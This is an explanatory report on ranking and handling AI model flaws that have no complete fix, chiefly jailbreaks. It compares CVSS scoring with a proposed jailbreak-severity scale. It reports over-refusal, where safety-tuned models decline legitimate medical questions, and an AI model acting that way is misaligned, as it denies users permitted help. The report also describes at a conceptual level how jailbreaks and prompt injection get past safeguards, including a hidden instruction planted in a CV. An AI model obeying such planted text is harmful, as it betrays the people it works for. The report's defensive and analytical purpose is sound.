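# Prioritizing AI Model Vulnerabilities That Have No Fix

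## What it means for a model flaw to have no fix

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and produces behavior the developer wanted to prevent, such as usable help with a cyberattack. Security researchers and ordinary users keep finding jailbreaks in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers can usually make a known jailbreak harder to use, but often cannot remove the weakness behind it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that it expected people to find many minor ones and some harmful ones in its own models.

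A developer in this position has a list of open flaws that it can't expect to clear. It has to decide which flaws to work on first, which to live with, and which are bad enough to justify withdrawing a capability, or a whole model, from everyone who uses it. For decades, software companies have also known of more flaws than they could repair at once, and the security field has built public lists, scores and decision rules to rank them. Those tools are mostly for deciding what to repair first, but a flaw in an AI model may have no repair.

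### The patch cycle

An ordinary software flaw usually starts as a programming mistake, which a programmer can often correct with a small change in one place (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022, *Securing AI*). First, someone finds the mistake and reports it to the supplier. Many disclosure policies then set an embargo, during which the finder stays silent while the supplier prepares a patch. An authorized organization, often the supplier itself, gives the flaw an identifier on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same flaw. The list held about 140,000 entries by August 2020. Ideally, the supplier publishes the entry and the patch together.

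After that, the work passes to the customers. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the steps. An organization finds out which of its machines run the affected software and decides how urgent the problem is. It obtains the patch, checks that it is genuine, tests it, installs it and confirms that it took effect. Then it keeps monitoring, because someone may restore the old version from a backup. Patching causes downtime and sometimes breaks things, but according to the guide, only a patch, an update or an upgrade can eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing functionality.

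Conventional computer systems also have flaws that are hard or impossible to patch. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws were in computer hardware, and Lohn and Hoffman note that the fixes came slowly and made machines run slower. If a vendor has stopped supporting a product, no patch will ever come. Security teams treat such cases as exceptions, but for jailbreaks they are closer to the norm.

### Why a jailbreak stays open

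A language model's behavior comes from training on data, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training changes surface behavior and leaves the underlying capability in place, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. A model that refuses a direct request may comply when the user rewords it, breaks it into steps or sets it in a different context. The developer can train against the reported wording, but another variant may still work.

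Fixing one flaw also changes a model's behavior elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum describes "over-refusal", in which a model that has had many such corrections starts to decline legitimate requests, including medical questions. Image classifiers showed the same pattern earlier. Lohn and Hoffman cite a competition to harden classifiers against subtle noise that causes errors. The winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, its training took over a billion images, and the attacks still worked more than half the time. Early research also suggested that defending against one attack can make another possible. A defense that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier for them to get the classifier to detect a tank that isn't there.

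Even an effective repair can have limits. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique in over 99 percent of cases, but other techniques would need to be tested separately. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

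Blocking a single jailbreak can improve security even when the model remains vulnerable to others. Jailbreaks are therefore an exception to the British government's position, quoted by Lohn and Hoffman, that fixing one vulnerability in inherently vulnerable software brings no security benefit. Blocking a technique that is already circulating online at least stops people who can copy a prompt but could not devise one. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also update it for every user at once, while most software suppliers must wait for customers to install a fix.

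### An early precedent

Security staff tried to fit a flaw of this kind into the existing system well before jailbreaks became a public concern. In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, published vulnerability note VU#425163. The note concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and specifically neural networks trained by gradient descent, the common method of adjusting a network in small steps that reduce its error.

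The note defines the flaw formally. If a trained network *f* gives an input *x* the label *y*, an attacker can find another input *x′* that differs from *x* by less than some small amount *ε* but that *f* gives an arbitrarily different label *y′*. Attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. In one demonstration on a closed course, stickers on the road surface made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

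CERT/CC wrote that it knew of no "specific practical solution", where a vulnerability note would normally point to a patch. It advised developers to train their models on examples of the attack, which makes attacks harder but still possible, and to add other defenses around the model. It left the fields for a severity score empty. It also notified no vendors, since the flaw was in a method rather than anyone's product.

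Later that year, three of the note's four writers and other colleagues considered what would follow if such flaws received CVE identifiers. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) found that the rules then in force favored giving VU#425163 an identifier. Several CERT/CC analysts disliked the idea, because many organizations require their staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, and this flaw had no patch to install. Spring and colleagues also scored the flaw on a standard severity scale and got 10.0, the maximum, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They made no final recommendation, but they foresaw that entries for such flaws would stay open for an unknown length of time.

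Jailbreaks also fit the list poorly. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) advise against counting the bypass of a detection system as a vulnerability, unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Many jailbreaks are such bypasses. Under the rules, assigners should also consider whether two flaws can be fixed independently when deciding whether to count them separately. That test is hard to apply to a hundred rewordings of one request when a given repair will stop only some of them.

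### Four meanings of "no fix"

When people say that a model flaw has no fix, they may be describing any of at least four situations, and a developer's options depend on which one it is.

The strictest claim is that no repair exists even in principle. NIST has described a proof by Vassilev, a specialist in attacks on machine learning, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof is about defenses as a whole, so it doesn't show that a particular jailbreak can't be blocked or that the next one will be easy to find.

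Saying that a flaw has no fix can also be the weaker claim that nobody has found one yet. For VU#425163, for example, CERT/CC reported only that it was "currently unaware" of one. In this case, a developer can reasonably put up temporary defenses and pay for research.

Often, though, the developer knows how to stop the behavior, but the safeguard would block too many harmless requests (false positives). For example, a software maintainer and an attacker might send identical requests to find security holes in a piece of code. Blocking every such request would close off that route to misuse, but it would also shut out the people who repair the software. In these cases, "no fix" means the developer has judged that the safeguard would do more harm than good, and that judgment can change as filters become more precise or the capability becomes more dangerous.

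The last situation arises with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can correct the next version, but the old copies keep running on other people's machines. Their owners can also train them further, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training. It is therefore most useful to act before release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes one way to do so. To estimate the worst case, the company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

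This report uses "unpatchable flaw" for all four. The term means a known flaw for which no available change removes the whole class of failure without unacceptable drawbacks. Two developers whose models share a flaw may disagree about whether it is unpatchable, because they may differ on which drawbacks are acceptable.

### The safeguards a request passes through

Safeguards are everything a developer puts between a model's dangerous capabilities and a person who would misuse them. Developers can start before any request arrives, by filtering the training data so that the model never learns certain material. However, much of that material also has good uses, and a model may piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless parts.

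Access limits come next because they determine who can send a request. A developer may verify users' identities or restrict some versions to approved users. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity.

A request from someone with access then typically reaches a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. If the request gets through, the main model's training may lead it to refuse. If the model answers, a classifier can check the answer as it is being written and cut it off. Afterwards, staff or automated systems search the logs for patterns of misuse, and the developer can end a session or, in severe cases, alert the police. Human reviewers handle ambiguous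 cases better than software, but they are slow and have to read what users wrote.

Each of these layers sometimes fails. Developers stack them, an approach called defense in depth, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. A prompt that defeats refusal training may achieve nothing if a classifier blocks the answer.

How much an attacker gains depends on the range of requests a jailbreak unlocks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so the attacker need not start again for every task. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. Its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.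 By its account, all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 were minor, and nobody had found a universal one. That assessment depends on where Anthropic itself drew the line between the margin and real harm.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safeguards, whereas in prompt injection a third party plants text that the model later reads and treats as an instruction. The user may then be the victim, such as a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there.

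The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw by making the database treat whatever the visitor types purely as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. For this reason, David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. Blocking a list of forbidden phrases won't solve it either, because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

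The two problems share a cause, but they allow different defenses. A system's designer can defend against prompt injection by limiting what the model can do. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should not also be able to send payments. Such limits help much less against a jailbreak, because the attacker is the person receiving the answer, and the answer itself may be the harm. From here on, this report focuses on jailbreaks and discusses prompt injection where evidence about it is relevant to them.

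### Accept, mitigate or block

Souppaya and Scarfone list four responses to a software vulnerability: accept the risk, mitigate it, transfer it or avoid it. Transferring the risk means sharing the consequences with another party, for instance by buying insurance. This helps little with an unfixable model flaw, because an insurer can compensate a developer for its losses but cannot undo the harm a misused model does to other people. The other three responses still apply, except that mitigation can no longer include installing a patch. It can only mean reducing the likelihood of misuse or the harm that results.

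Accepting a flaw means leaving it in place and recording the remaining risk. Lohn and Hoffman recount that OpenAI once noticed a bug affecting its GPT-3 model but decided it was not critical enough to justify retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Acceptance costs the developer almost nothing at first. The possible victims of misuse bear the risk, though they had no part in the decision and will seldom know about it. The risk can also grow later, since attackers are more likely to work on a flaw once it is public.

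Mitigation burdens more people than a fix would. Classifiers use computing power and slow down answers, and the logs that help investigators also contain the private conversations of people who did nothing wrong. The greatest burden usually falls on honest users whose work resembles an attack, such as programmers looking for bugs. Mitigation reduces the risk, but the developer has to estimate by how much.

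Blocking means removing a capability, access or the model itself. It gives the most protection, but everyone who relied on what was removed loses it. A developer can block the public and keep serving approved users. But a block can affect much more than the flaw behind it, as when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in June 2026 after a US government order. Developers mostly lose the option to block an open-weight model once they release it.

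There are four main approaches to choosing among these responses when many flaws need attention. One ranks flaws by severity, meaning how much harm each would do if someone used it. Another ranks them by predicted exploitation, so a moderate flaw that criminals are expected to use soon comes before a severe one that nobody is expected to use. A third skips ranking and asks a fixed set of questions about each flaw's context, and the answers determine the action. The fourth builds defenses against whole classes of attack, on the view that sorting individual jailbreaks is a poor use of time when new variants keep appearing.

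## How CVSS rates severity, and where it fails

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate the severity of software flaws. A rater describes a flaw by choosing from short lists of options, and a formula turns those choices into a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that serves computer security response teams, owns the system and publishes its rules.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* makes a modest case for CVSS. One method covers every vendor's products. Anyone who publishes a score must also publish the choices behind it, so customers who think the score is too high can see which choice they disagree with. The score should not depend on who assigns it, although the supplier usually does. Scores up to 3.9 are labeled Low, those from 4.0 Medium, from 7.0 High and from 9.0 Critical. A developer with a long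 list of jailbreaks could use all of this if the rating options suited jailbreaks.

CVSS version 3.1 has three parts. The base score covers properties of a flaw that stay the same everywhere. Temporal metrics adjust it for things that change over time, such as the release of attack code or a patch. Environmental metrics adjust it for one organization's own systems. Suppliers typically publish only the base score.

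### The version 3.1 formula

The base score depends on eight ratings. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person must do something, such as open a file. Three describe the damage: whether secrets get out (confidentiality), whether information can still be trusted (integrity), and whether the system keeps working (availability). The last rating, scope, describes whether the damage crosses a security boundary, as when an attack on one program affects resources that a different authority controls.

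Each option has a constant. With scope unchanged, the constants are:

| Rating | Options and constants |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | none 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

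The formula then has three steps:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

The impact step uses the same formula as the probability that at least one of three independent events happens, so a second kind of damage raises the result by less than it would alone. If impact is zero, the overall score is zero. Exploitability is a product, so one obstacle reduces the whole value. If an attack needs high privileges, for example, exploitability falls by about two-thirds.

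When scope changes, the impact formula becomes steeper, requiring privileges lowers the score by less, and the sum of impact and exploitability rises by 8 percent.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023, replacing the scoring formula with a lookup table. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), its working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts compared examples from the sets, and the group used their answers to rank the sets. The table gives each set a score, and a small adjustment separates the combinations within a set.

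FIRST also changed the ratings. It removed scope, and raters now record damage to the vulnerable system and to "subsequent systems" separately, rating confidentiality, integrity and availability for each. A new rating covers conditions an attack needs that nobody set up as a defense, such as lucky timing. The temporal group became the threat group, with a single rating for how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw. New supplemental ratings give customers more information but never alter the score.

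### Scoring a jailbreak

Suppose a jailbreak works reliably on a public chatbot, over the internet, with no special access and no help from anyone else. The rater decides that the model's output can no longer be trusted to follow the developer's rules, and calls this a low loss of integrity. Nothing secret leaks, the service keeps running, and scope is unchanged. In version 3.1:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
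- Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412
- Base score = 5.299, which rounds up to 5.3

The 5.3 is a Medium score, and it's the same whether the jailbreak produces insults or practical help with a weapon, because the chatbot's data and service are in the same condition afterwards. The harm comes later, when a person uses the answer, and it falls on people and systems outside the one the rater is scoring. Almost three-quarters of the score comes from how easy the attack is, and many jailbreaks of public chatbots would get the same four ratings for ease of attack.

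FIRST's specifications for both versions list "life or property threatened" among the factors outside the scope of CVSS. Under both, raters count only what the attacker gains from the exploit, compared with the access the attacker already had to the system. The rules don't account for what the attacker could have obtained elsewhere, even though a jailbreak adds little danger if it produces an answer that anyone can find in a textbook.

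Version 4.0 raises the same jailbreak's score to 6.9, which is still Medium. An entry in Mend.io's *Vulnerability Database* differs from the example only in having low confidentiality impact instead of low integrity impact, and it scores 5.3 in version 3 and 6.9 in version 4.0. The code of *CVSS::v4*, an open-source implementation of version 4.0, puts the two cases in the same set. The increase is the same whether the jailbreak produces insults or help with weapons.

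The subsequent-system ratings seem to offer a remedy, but they are hard to apply consistently. If a jailbreak helps someone break into a company's network, the damage is to a system outside the model. FIRST tells raters to limit impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve, and several steps between the model's answer and the break-in depend on the attacker's skill and the target's defenses. One rater might therefore choose None and another High. Only High would raise the score in this example, because the algorithm groups Low with None and has no lower set to adjust toward.

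Version 4.0 also has a Safety value, which applies when someone "can be predictably injured" by the exploit. README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* describes it as an extension to connected devices and industrial equipment, and mentions an attack on a US water utility. An attacker who takes over such equipment can hurt someone directly, but after a jailbreak a person still has to build the weapon or carry out the attack, so it is debatable whether an injury is predictable.

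Even a rater who accepts the argument gets limited use from the Safety value. It affects the score only as an environmental rating, which customers choose for their own circumstances. A supplier can report it as a supplemental rating, but that doesn't change the score. A developer running its own model might reasonably act as its own customer and apply the value, which would distinguish jailbreaks that help with weapons from those that produce insults. But Safety has a single level for everything from one person's major injury to many deaths, so it could not distinguish a jailbreak that helps someone make a crude weapon from one that helps start an epidemic.

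The trade news site SecurityWeek reported that security specialists in healthcare and industry had long made a similar complaint, that CVSS scores could mislead because they left out factors specific to those sectors. CVSS version 3.1 introduced a framework for adding such factors alongside the official ratings. A group of AI developers could use it to add a rating for harm, but the example's official base score would remain 5.3. Anthropic instead proposed a separate scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for jailbreaks that help with hacking.

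### Where the weights come from

Constants such as 0.22 and 8.22 come from expert judgment, not measurement. For version 3, FIRST's working group rated real vulnerabilities and sorted combinations of ratings into Low, Medium, High and Critical. It then worked with the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores matched these levels to within half a point. A combination that the working group considered High could therefore score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. The working group had gone through a similar process for version 2. *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Mell and Scarfone, 2007) lists seven drafts of the version 2 base equation.

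In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at CERT/CC objected that FIRST had not justified the formula either formally or empirically. They developed the criticism in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021). FIRST lists two of the five, Art Manion and Deana Shick, as members of the working group for version 3.1.

Part of their objection is to the arithmetic. None, Low and High are ordinal categories, which have an order but no set distance between them. But the formula assigns 0.22 to Low and 0.56 to High, then multiplies and adds these numbers as if they were measurements.

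These choices affect the ranking. For an easy network attack like the one in the example, version 3.1 gives 7.3 to a low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability together, and 7.5 to a high loss of integrity alone. Someone might reasonably prefer the opposite order, and nothing in the ratings justifies either one. Version 4.0 gives such an attack 6.9 whether it causes a low loss of one of the three or of all three, while version 3.1 scores those two cases two points apart.

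Defenders can answer that the formula only needs to reproduce expert judgment, however strange its terms look. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, by Mell, Spring and colleagues, compared version 3 scores with the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS and found an average difference of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. So the formula matches its maintainers' judgment fairly closely, and Spring, who helped show this, is also its leading critic. Version 4.0 goes further by ranking combinations of metric values directly.

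This reply works for ordinary software to the extent that the experts are right about software, but it is much weaker for jailbreaks. The working group set the weights by looking at real software vulnerabilities, where the main harm is usually losing data or service, and nobody asked the experts to compare a leaked password with advice on making a toxin.

### Whether raters agree

A shared scale is useful only if different people give the same flaw roughly the same score. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, by Julia Wunder and colleagues (2024), surveyed 196 CVSS users, who rated common types of vulnerability and disagreed on several of the ratings. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68 percent gave flaws different severity ratings than they had in the main study. Most participants were aware of the problems and still considered CVSS useful.

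Official data show that organizations also rate the same flaw differently. NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose analysts rate flaws and compare their ratings with those of the organizations that reported the flaws. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 04/02/2026* (2026), the security company Patchstack agreed with the analysts on 228 of 320 ratings, or 71.3 percent. For one flaw, Patchstack found no loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity, while the analysts rated both losses High because the description listed no limiting factors. Patchstack's ratings give a score of 6.5, and the analysts' give at least 9.1.

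Agreement was lower, at 62.5 percent, in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2025* (2025), which covers an independent vulnerability database. It reached 97.8 percent in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Oracle as of 01/30/2026* (2026). Oracle rates flaws in its own products, which may explain the difference. Raters can evidently apply the definitions consistently when they know the system well and the flaw is familiar. Because raters publish their choices, anyone can see where they differ.

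A jailbreak lacks the second of those conditions. The specification leaves room for several readings of the example above, and version 3.1 gives these results:

| Reading of the same jailbreak | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The answer damages no data and no service, so there is no impact | 0.0 | None |
| An ordinary user account counts as a low privilege | 4.3 | Medium |
| The example as first scored | 5.3 | Medium |
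| The harm falls outside the developer's authority, so scope changes | 5.8 | Medium |
| Safeguards have failed completely, so integrity loss is High | 7.5 | High |
| Integrity loss is High and scope changes | 8.6 | High |

Each of these readings is plausible. The definition of a high integrity loss includes "a complete loss of protection", which could describe a universal jailbreak well. Spring and colleagues scored attacks on image classifiers even higher, at 10.0. Two developers could both follow the rules and rank the same jailbreak at opposite ends of their lists.

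### Severity, exploitation and risk

Many organizations use CVSS to decide what to fix first, which makes sense only if attackers tend to use the flaws that score high. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether they do in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014). They used the method that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, comparing vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with a control group of similar vulnerabilities. If CVSS scores predicted exploitation, high scores should have been clearly more common among the exploited vulnerabilities than among the controls.

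Allodi and Massacci found that fixing a flaw because of its high CVSS score was equivalent to choosing flaws at random. Published demonstration code was a significantly better guide, and the presence of an exploit on criminal markets was the best. The scores and attacks they studied are more than a decade old, and the study could count only detected attacks. FIRST evidently took the work seriously, as it later listed Allodi in the working group for CVSS version 3.1 and Massacci in the group for version 4.0.

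Under FIRST's rules, the base score is not meant to predict attacks. Raters are told to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw, and customers are supposed to add evidence about attackers through the temporal or threat metrics. In version 3.1, this evidence changes the score little. A flaw that scores 9.8 drops to 9.0, still Critical, if nobody has written attack code for it. Version 4.0 gives threat evidence more prominence, but if a customer has none, the flaw is scored as if attacks were already happening. A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability of exploitation directly.

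These threat ratings would distinguish poorly between jailbreaks. Turning a software flaw into working attack code can take considerable skill, so the existence of that code is informative. But with many jailbreaks, the prompt that demonstrates the flaw is also the working attack, and anyone can copy it once a researcher publishes it in full. Most published jailbreaks would therefore soon reach the upper categories, whether or not criminals were interested in them.

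Risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is. The *Vulnerability Metrics* page of NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Yet Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* observes that most providers use the base score, which contains no information about current attacks or a particular customer's systems. FIRST now asks publishers to label scores by the ratings they include, such as "CVSS-B" for base ratings only and "CVSS-BTE" for base, threat and environmental ratings.

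Better labels and fuller data may be enough for ordinary software, where the base score captures most of the direct damage. For a jailbreak, the base score leaves out the damage that matters most. Even if a developer had perfect information about attackers, they would still be multiplying it by a severity score that is the same whether the jailbreak produces insults or help with weapons.

### Fifty-six attacks on language models

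The worked example is a single case. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tried a larger test with 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. The types included white-box jailbreaks (which require access to a model's internals), black-box jailbreaks (which do not), prompt injection, model theft and the poisoning of training data.

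The researchers scored every attack with CVSS and three other systems. DREAD is an older method in which a rater scores factors such as damage and the number of affected users. The OWASP Risk Rating combines likelihood and impact. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that recommends an action instead of giving a number. Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, rated each factor independently. The researchers averaged and rounded the results, then checked the models' reasoning themselves.

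The study measured how much each factor's values varied across attacks, to see whether the factor distinguished between them. For DREAD and OWASP, it used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, whose values are categories, it used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same value and greatest when the attacks are spread evenly across the options. Scores varied little across the attacks. Factors with a fixed set of options, such as those in CVSS, distinguished least between attacks, and more general factors did better.

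This agrees with the worked example, but the method could have produced some of the sameness. Averaging three raters' scores and rounding the result tends to pull scores toward the middle. The language models may also have been poor raters. The researchers tested them on nine known software flaws, and the models reproduced all the official CVSS ratings for seven. However, the flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, so the models could have seen the published ratings in training. On SSVC, the models matched all four official values for just one flaw. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw.

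Later evidence makes the worry about the raters more serious. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight language models 240 real vulnerability reports, each with a CVSS rating that the vendor and the reporter had agreed on. With the best prompts, the two most accurate models, one of them GPT-4o, chose the right severity level 49.58 percent of the time. Always answering "Medium" would have been right 39.17 percent of the time. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated the severity of at least 45 percent of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 Low reports. If models rate mild flaws too high, different attacks will look more alike than they are. The reports concerned conventional software, so the error rates may not apply exactly to attacks on language models.

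Low variation in scores counts against a scoring system only if the attacks really differ in severity, and showing that would take an independent measure of the harm they do. The study is best read as support for a suspicion that the CVSS definitions already give good reason to hold.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, accept the finding but think CVSS can still work if raters stop scoring attacks in isolation. They model a hospital assistant built on a language model and draw trees of the steps an attacker would take toward a goal, such as leaking health records or causing unsafe medical advice. They use the exploitability part of CVSS to estimate how feasible each path is, and take the impact from the goal it reaches. The same prompt can then lead to very different results, depending on what the model is connected to.

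This is a good way to analyze prompt injection and other attacks on a particular application, because the designer can list the connected systems and the possible goals. It is harder to apply to a jailbreak of a general chatbot, because the path leaves the system as soon as the attacker reads the answer, and the developer has to guess the goal. The method also supports the criticism of the base score in one respect, because it takes the size of the harm from the attacker's goal and uses CVSS mainly for the difficulty of the attack.

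### How CVSS treated a flaw with no fix

Version 3.1 had a temporal metric called remediation level, which rated whether a fix existed and multiplied the base score by a constant. The constant was 0.95 for an official fix, 0.96 for a temporary fix and 0.97 for an unofficial workaround. If there was no solution, or nobody could apply it, the rating was "Unavailable" and the constant was 1. FIRST reasoned that a flaw becomes less urgent as its remedy becomes more final.

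An official fix would lower the example jailbreak's score from 5.3 to 5.1. With no fix, the score would stay at 5.3. The largest possible difference was half a point, for a flaw that scored 10. "Unavailable" had the same effect as leaving the rating blank, so the score was identical for a flaw that nobody could ever fix and one that nobody had checked for a fix. On a list of only unpatchable flaws, every score would be multiplied by 1, so the order would not change.

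The rating assumes that flaws will be patched, so a flaw's score is highest at first and falls when the patch arrives. A jailbreak with no fix would stay at its highest score indefinitely. That score might describe the danger fairly, but it would not help a developer decide whether to accept the flaw, add a safeguard or remove the capability.

Safeguards fit better in the environmental metrics, where an organization can change a base rating to reflect its own defenses. If a developer adds a classifier that makes the example jailbreak much harder to use, the developer can change attack complexity from low to high, which lowers the score from 5.3 to 3.7. But attack complexity has only two levels, so a filter that stops 60 percent of attempts could justify the same change as one that stops over 99 percent, as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 did with one technique. The calculation also leaves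 out how much the filter hinders honest users.

FIRST removed remediation level in version 4.0, according to the list of changes in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*. The nearest replacement is a supplemental rating called Vulnerability Response Effort, which describes how much work customers must do to respond to a flaw. Its highest level includes equipment that nobody can repair and the owner must replace. Supplemental ratings do not affect the score, so a version 4.0 score does not reflect whether a flaw can be fixed.

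## Severity scales made for jailbreaks

CVSS ratings describe damage to a computer system, but the damage from a jailbreak usually happens outside that system. One remedy is to keep severity scores but choose ratings that fit jailbreaks. Anthropic argued for this on June 30, 2026, when it announced the return of Fable 5. Without an agreed scale, it wrote, developers have no standard for which findings to work on first, and governments have none for when to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners, similarly argues that if nobody will ever fully solve a type of security problem, organizations need a common way to describe how bad each instance is.

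Anthropic outlined a scale in the same announcement and later published a fuller draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. CJS covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking.

### What CJS measures

A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real-world problem.

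| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
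| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The rater scores capability gain from 0 to 4 by comparing the model's output with what attackers can already get from vulnerability scanners, public attack software and other AI models. Anthropic lowers the score if only some of the outputs work and it takes an expert to pick them out, because the attacker still has to supply the judgment that the model was supposed to replace.

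Raters should not assume that a jailbreak makes a model much less capable. Earlier research had found that complicated jailbreaks made models worse at the task itself, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks, using Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The performance of Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, fell by 33.1 percent on average, but more capable models lost less, and the most advanced jailbreaks barely reduced performance. A good jailbreak of a leading model may therefore give an attacker nearly all of that model's advantage over other available tools.

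Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models an attacker needs once they know the technique. A jailbreak that takes days of careful prompting but produces attacks an expert couldn't write would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

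The comparison with existing tools also affects what Anthropic tries to block. Its classifiers for Fable 5 sort requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system is prohibited. Finding a software vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk if they could. So when another developer releases a better model, some requests may move from high-risk to low-risk, and a jailbreak that unlocks them becomes less severe.

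### From four scores to a level

The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a famous prompt that works on the first try for many tasks could get top scores on the other three axes, even if the model only repeated textbook information.

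Above zero, a point on any axis counts the same. Raising capability gain from 1 to 4 adds three points, and so does raising each of the other three axes by one. A jailbreak that gives novices a little help could therefore get the same total as one that greatly speeds up experts, if the first is slightly broader, easier to use and better known.

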